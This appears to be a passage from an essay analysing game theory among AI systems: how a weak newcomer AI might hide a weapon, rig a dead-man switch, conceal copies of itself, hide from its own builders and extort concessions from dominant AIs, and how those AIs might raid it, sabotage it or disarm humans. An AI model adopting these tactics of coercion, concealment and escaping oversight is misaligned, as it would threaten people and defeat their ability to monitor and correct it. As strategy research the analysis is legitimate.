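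## What would the newcomer gain from being able to do damage?

The newcomer would gain from being able to do damage only if it could obtain something in return for not attacking, such as a protected territory for its builders. If it simply wrecked half of the incumbents' power stations, it would still own only a warehouse of old chips, which it would probably soon lose.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a checklist for deterring an opponent. There must be a red line, an act that triggers the harm and that the opponent cannot avoid if it does the unwanted thing. Whoever makes the threat must be able to state the line clearly and notice when the opponent crosses it. The opponent must believe that the threatener is able and willing to carry out the threat. The harm must also outweigh what the opponent would gain, and the opponent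 must base its choices on such harms and gains.

A newcomer could easily say "stay out of our territory", and incumbents would presumably weigh the consequences carefully. It would have more trouble noticing a violation, because incumbents might take over its computers without leaving any sign. Its willingness to retaliate would also be doubtful, because an attack would not bring back territory the incumbents had already seized, and they could punish any of its builders who were still alive.

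### Surviving the first strike

The incumbents could also try a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the newcomer's weapon before the newcomer can use it. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modeled a contest in which a leading AI attacks as soon as it can and a later one prepares a defense as soon as it can. The leader wins if

attack time < lag time + defense time

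In one illustration, the second AI starts months after the leader, while attack and defense each take days. With the probabilities assumed for that case, the leader has at least a 92 percent chance of ending up with no rival.

The leader in the model knows exactly where it stands in relation to its rival. Under that assumption, incumbents that could raid the warehouse in a day would always win this contest, because the newcomer's lag would be years or decades. But a newcomer that can hide also has however long the incumbents take to find it. If they needed 90 days to find the warehouse and one day to raid it, the newcomer would have 91 days to prepare.

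The newcomer needs only its weapon to survive the raid in order to retaliate. It might hide a device that attacks automatically if it stops receiving a regular signal from the warehouse. This would also make the threat more credible, since nobody would have to decide to retaliate. But a fault as simple as a broken antenna could start the attack by accident. If such an accident had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the chance over 50 years would be about 40 percent. That risk would give even incumbents that were content to leave the newcomer alone a good reason to look for the device.

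### Showing a weapon without losing it

The newcomer would have to tell the incumbents about its weapon to gain anything from it, and that might ruin the weapon. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes this problem in human arsenals. A tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a secret way into the enemy's computers may not, because the enemy can fix the flaw. A weapon kept secret deters nobody, and the enemy may not believe a claim made without proof. A demonstration is more convincing, but it helps the enemy develop a countermeasure.

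In the 1960s, the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the ability.

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) found that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they might be able to duplicate it and the enemy may struggle to respond. A newcomer with only one usable flaw in the incumbents' software would be in the opposite position. A newcomer with three could use one in a harmless demonstration. If the incumbents' investigation then had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing each of the other two, the newcomer would have a 75 percent chance of keeping at least one. However, the incumbents would then know that somebody was attacking them.

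Cryptography offers a partial solution. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why, and researchers have built such proofs for some real software flaws. A newcomer with a copy of the incumbents' software could prove that it knew how to break in without showing them how. But the incumbents would then know which program to search for flaws, and they are much better at searching than the newcomer.

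States have sometimes shown what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, according to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false technical details. In 1988, the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering the aircraft. Unlike the Americans, the newcomer would have to deceive opponents far more capable than itself.

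A common flaw may be the easiest weapon to get that could hurt a well-established AI, but it is also unusually easy to ruin by revealing it. A hidden nuclear warhead would be more likely to remain usable after the newcomer revealed it, but would be much harder to get.

### What would an incumbent pay?

Suppose the newcomer has overcome these difficulties. It can make one attack, which has a 10 percent chance of destroying 5 percent of what an incumbent values. It will certainly attack if the incumbent refuses its demand and certainly hold back if the incumbent agrees. Refusing then costs the incumbent, on average,

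0.10 × 5% = 0.5%

of everything it values. If it has no other option, it gains by conceding anything worth less than that. For an incumbent that valued only energy and controlled the Earth's present supply, 0.5 percent would be 100 gigawatts, enough to run 100,000 of the newcomer's warehouses.

The incumbent would concede less if it doubted the newcomer's promise not to attack, because the value of a concession depends on how much it reduces the chance of an attack. If an attack would cause a 0.5 percent loss, and the incumbent put the chance of one at 40 percent after refusing and 10 percent after agreeing, a concession would reduce its expected loss by only 0.3 × 0.5 percent, or 0.15 percent. A newcomer can therefore weaken its position by seeming unlikely to attack after a refusal or likely to attack even after a concession.

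The incumbent could also raid the warehouse. Assume that it would lose 0.01 percent of what it values by doing so, and that the newcomer's weapon may survive the raid and be used anyway, with the same 10 percent chance of success.

| Chance that the weapon survives the raid | Incumbent's expected loss if it raids | Most it would concede |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
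| 50% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| 100% | 0.51% | 0.50% |

In bargaining, a weapon that always survives is worth 50 times as much as one that never does, although both would do the same damage if used. The newcomer might therefore gain more by making its weapon harder to find than by making it more powerful.

The newcomer could also ask for very little. Ten megawatts would be a great deal to the engineers but only 0.00005 percent of the Earth's energy supply. The raid would take 200 times as much, so the incumbent would do better to grant the request even if the raid were certain to work. If there were nothing else to consider, a weak newcomer that wanted little would have a good chance of getting it.

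### The next demand

Giving the newcomer what it demands leaves it able to do damage, so it can make further demands. If the incumbent expects ten equal demands and the total must stay below 0.5 percent, it should agree to less than 0.05 percent each time.

The concession might also make the newcomer stronger. Ten extra megawatts would give it eleven times its previous power. Suppose this raised its chance of a successful attack to 20 percent and its weapon's chance of surviving a raid from 20 to 50 percent. The incumbent would then expect to lose 1 percent by refusing the next demand, or 0.51 percent by raiding. It would expect to lose only 0.11 percent by raiding today. Ten megawatts no longer looks like a small concession if it could lead to a demand nearly 5,000 times as large.

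That second demand would come to about a quarter of a percent. The incumbent would have to agree to it, because by then it would lose twice as much by raiding. It therefore does better to raid now.

Even an honest newcomer would face this problem. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) draws on an older finding about war: a side that is growing stronger cannot convincingly promise to honor the present deal later. Its opponent may therefore prefer to act while it still can.

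The incumbents' promises would be just as doubtful if they were the ones growing. In Mohseni's model, an AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them will leave them a given share of resources only if it would lose a larger share of its output in a conflict. Suppose the incumbent could get 0.1 units of output from the engineers' territory, but its expected loss from the newcomer's threat is 0.5 units. The incumbent leaves the territory alone. If it becomes ten times as productive and the expected loss stays at 0.5, it could get a full unit from the same land, so it takes the land. The newcomer keeps its leverage only if the damage it can do grows as fast as the incumbent's productivity.

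Mohseni recommends that humans set up binding commitments while they still have leverage, but points out that these must constrain a party that may later outthink whoever enforces them.

Imitators could also turn a small concession into a large loss. If conceding to one group with a warehouse led 99 others to build their own and demand the same, the incumbent would gain by conceding only if it lost less than 0.005 percent each time, half of what it would lose by carrying out a raid that always works. An incumbent might refuse even a trivial request in order to discourage imitators, or make sure that nobody else could get the chips.

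### Disarming people in advance

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* takes this reasoning much further. The author expects advanced AI to make some extremely destructive weapons cheap, and thinks defending against all of them would be impossible or too expensive. Mutual deterrence breaks down as more people hold such weapons. If each holder had a 0.1 percent chance per year of using one recklessly, the yearly risk of disaster would be about 1 percent with ten holders and nearly 100 percent with 10,000. The author concludes that whoever gets superintelligence first must keep everyone else from getting the weapons or the AI that could design them.

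The author also argues for acting early, because as AI gets cheaper to train, controlling it requires enforcement that is more intrusive and less effective. The author imagines the United States and China taking over the AI supply chain together. Others could still use AI, for example to discover medicines, but only systems that would refuse to help with weapons.

The same weapons could protect a weaker party that already had them, as North Korea's have. The post suggests that a few powerful people who cared about everybody else could use the threat of retaliation to stop their rivals from harming the public. But Choussat thinks that nuclear deterrents probably only buy time for a state to build forces that are more likely to survive a first strike. In either case, the weapons help whoever gets them before the strongest side acts, while anyone who might get them later becomes a target.

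One reader of the post thought that cheap weapons that favor attackers would be good for ordinary people. The reader doubted that a handful of people could ever defeat the strongest powers, but thought they could hurt them. Rulers exploit people who can't hurt them, the reader argued, and the masses gained political power when firearms allowed a peasant to shoot a knight. History only partly supports this view, since China had gunpowder by the ninth century and remained a monarchy for another thousand years. Widely available weapons would also expose everyone to harm from the most reckless person who had one.

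Fear of a newcomer could therefore make life worse for humans even if nobody ever built one. Incumbents might ration chips, watch electricity meters, inspect laboratories and forbid people to train their own AI. This policing would be relatively mild, and an incumbent that found it easier to remove people might do that instead. The more damage a newcomer could do, the more the incumbents would give up to prevent anyone from building it.

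People might promise not to build a newcomer in return for guaranteed rights. If there is a 50 percent chance that they would otherwise build the one in the example, the incumbent's expected loss is 0.25 percent. But if the incumbent could prevent the newcomer by controlling chips at a cost of 0.001 percent, it would pay no more than that for the promise. On the scale of $100 trillion a year, that is $1 billion, or about 12 cents per person.

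### The attacker's dilemma

Incumbents would have less reason to disarm everyone if potential attackers expected to be caught. In 2009, the security writer Richard Bejtlich described an "intruder's dilemma", in which the defender needs to notice only one sign of the intruder. This reverses a common saying among security specialists that a defender must succeed every time and an attacker only once. If an attack takes ten steps and each has a 10 percent chance of giving the attacker away, the attacker finishes unnoticed only 35 percent of the time.

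Suppose the newcomer gains *G* if its attack succeeds. With probability *q*, the incumbents catch it first, and it gains nothing and loses *L*. Attacking makes sense only if

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*

In the ten-step attack, *q* is 65 percent, so a punishment slightly more than half as large as the gain is enough to deter it. If *q* is 90 percent, a punishment one-ninth as large as the gain is enough. Incumbents that were very good at detection could therefore deter attacks with fairly mild punishments, without restricting everyone in advance.

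The newcomer's builders could also reveal it to the incumbents. If each of 20 engineers had an independent 5 percent chance of informing them, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64 percent. The incumbents could raise that chance by offering a reward and a promise of safety. A newcomer that no longer needed its builders could avoid this risk by hiding from them, but hiding from 20 people who work in the same warehouse would be difficult.

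A commenter on LessWrong objected that a superintelligence might not fear punishment. It could first move some of its assets underground or into space, where rivals couldn't watch them, and then expand as fast as possible. It would have little reason to worry about retaliation that couldn't reach its backups. In the formula, hidden assets reduce *L*. If they cut the loss to a twentieth of the possible gain, even a 90 percent chance of getting caught would not deter an attack. The incumbents would need a more than 95 percent chance of catching it.

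This is a serious problem among near-equals, but a newcomer already struggling to hide a warehouse could hardly build a secret factory in space. It might manage to hide a copy of itself on a few disks. Whether that made it fearless would depend on its goals, because a copy on a disk does nothing until someone runs it on a computer. If the newcomer cared about its builders, it would also risk losing them, and it could not back them up.

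### Sabotage before a project matures

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a regime for great powers called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which depends on sabotaging a rival's project before it can produce a superintelligence. Its escalation ladder starts with covert sabotage and rises through open cyberattacks to physical strikes and wider hostilities, so the rival has chances to back down.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticized the comparison with nuclear deterrence, in part because victims may not know who sabotaged them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence by sabotage relies on preemption rather than retaliation, so the prospect of losing its project can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. They also argued that today's large AI projects make good targets,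 because their data centers are too big and hot to hide easily and protecting them would slow the projects.

MIRI's essay expresses doubt that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, adds that a state might not believe its rivals would sabotage its project, even if they would. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a regime based on such threats is likely to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms would undermine it.

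The newcomer would be too late to use this strategy to stop the incumbents from becoming superintelligent. It could still threaten a new project, such as a set of solar collectors around the Sun, while the project was small. Humans would have had far more leverage of this kind before the incumbents took over.

But the incumbents could use the strategy against the newcomer with few of the difficulties that states face. The newcomer's project would be immature and confined to one building, and it would have no army to retaliate with. The incumbents would have to find the project first, but that shouldn't be too hard if they run the power stations and can see where the electricity goes.

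Sabotage could stop the engineers without deterring them. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss an objection from the political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who point out that a country loses its AI program whether it gives it up or a rival wrecks it, so the country may as well keep going. The engineers would be in the same position if the incumbents only confiscated chips. To deter them, the incumbents would have to threaten something worse or offer a reward for stopping.

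### A newcomer that wants only destruction

A newcomer that wanted only to destroy would have nothing to negotiate. Someone might build it for revenge, or a mistake in training might give it that goal. It would not have to keep a promise or survive the attack. It also would not have to choose between hiding its weapon and profiting from it, so it could stay silent until it was ready.

Threats and concessions would be useless against such a newcomer, so the incumbents could protect themselves only by keeping it from getting a weapon or by limiting the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly propose deterrence to restrain rival states, but controls on chips and AI models to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists.

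The possibility of a purely destructive newcomer would also hurt one that was willing to bargain, because the incumbents might not be able to tell them apart. In the earlier example, a raid has an expected loss of 0.11 percent. If there is a 30 percent chance that the newcomer will attack no matter what the incumbent does, an incumbent that leaves it alone would lose 0.3 × 0.5%, or 0.15 percent, on average. The incumbent would do better to raid, even if the newcomer had asked for nothing. With these numbers, it would raid any newcomer it thought had more than a 22 percent chance of being purely destructive.

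A peaceful newcomer could try to save itself by letting the incumbents inspect its program. They might be able to work out what it wanted, but they would probably find its weapon too.
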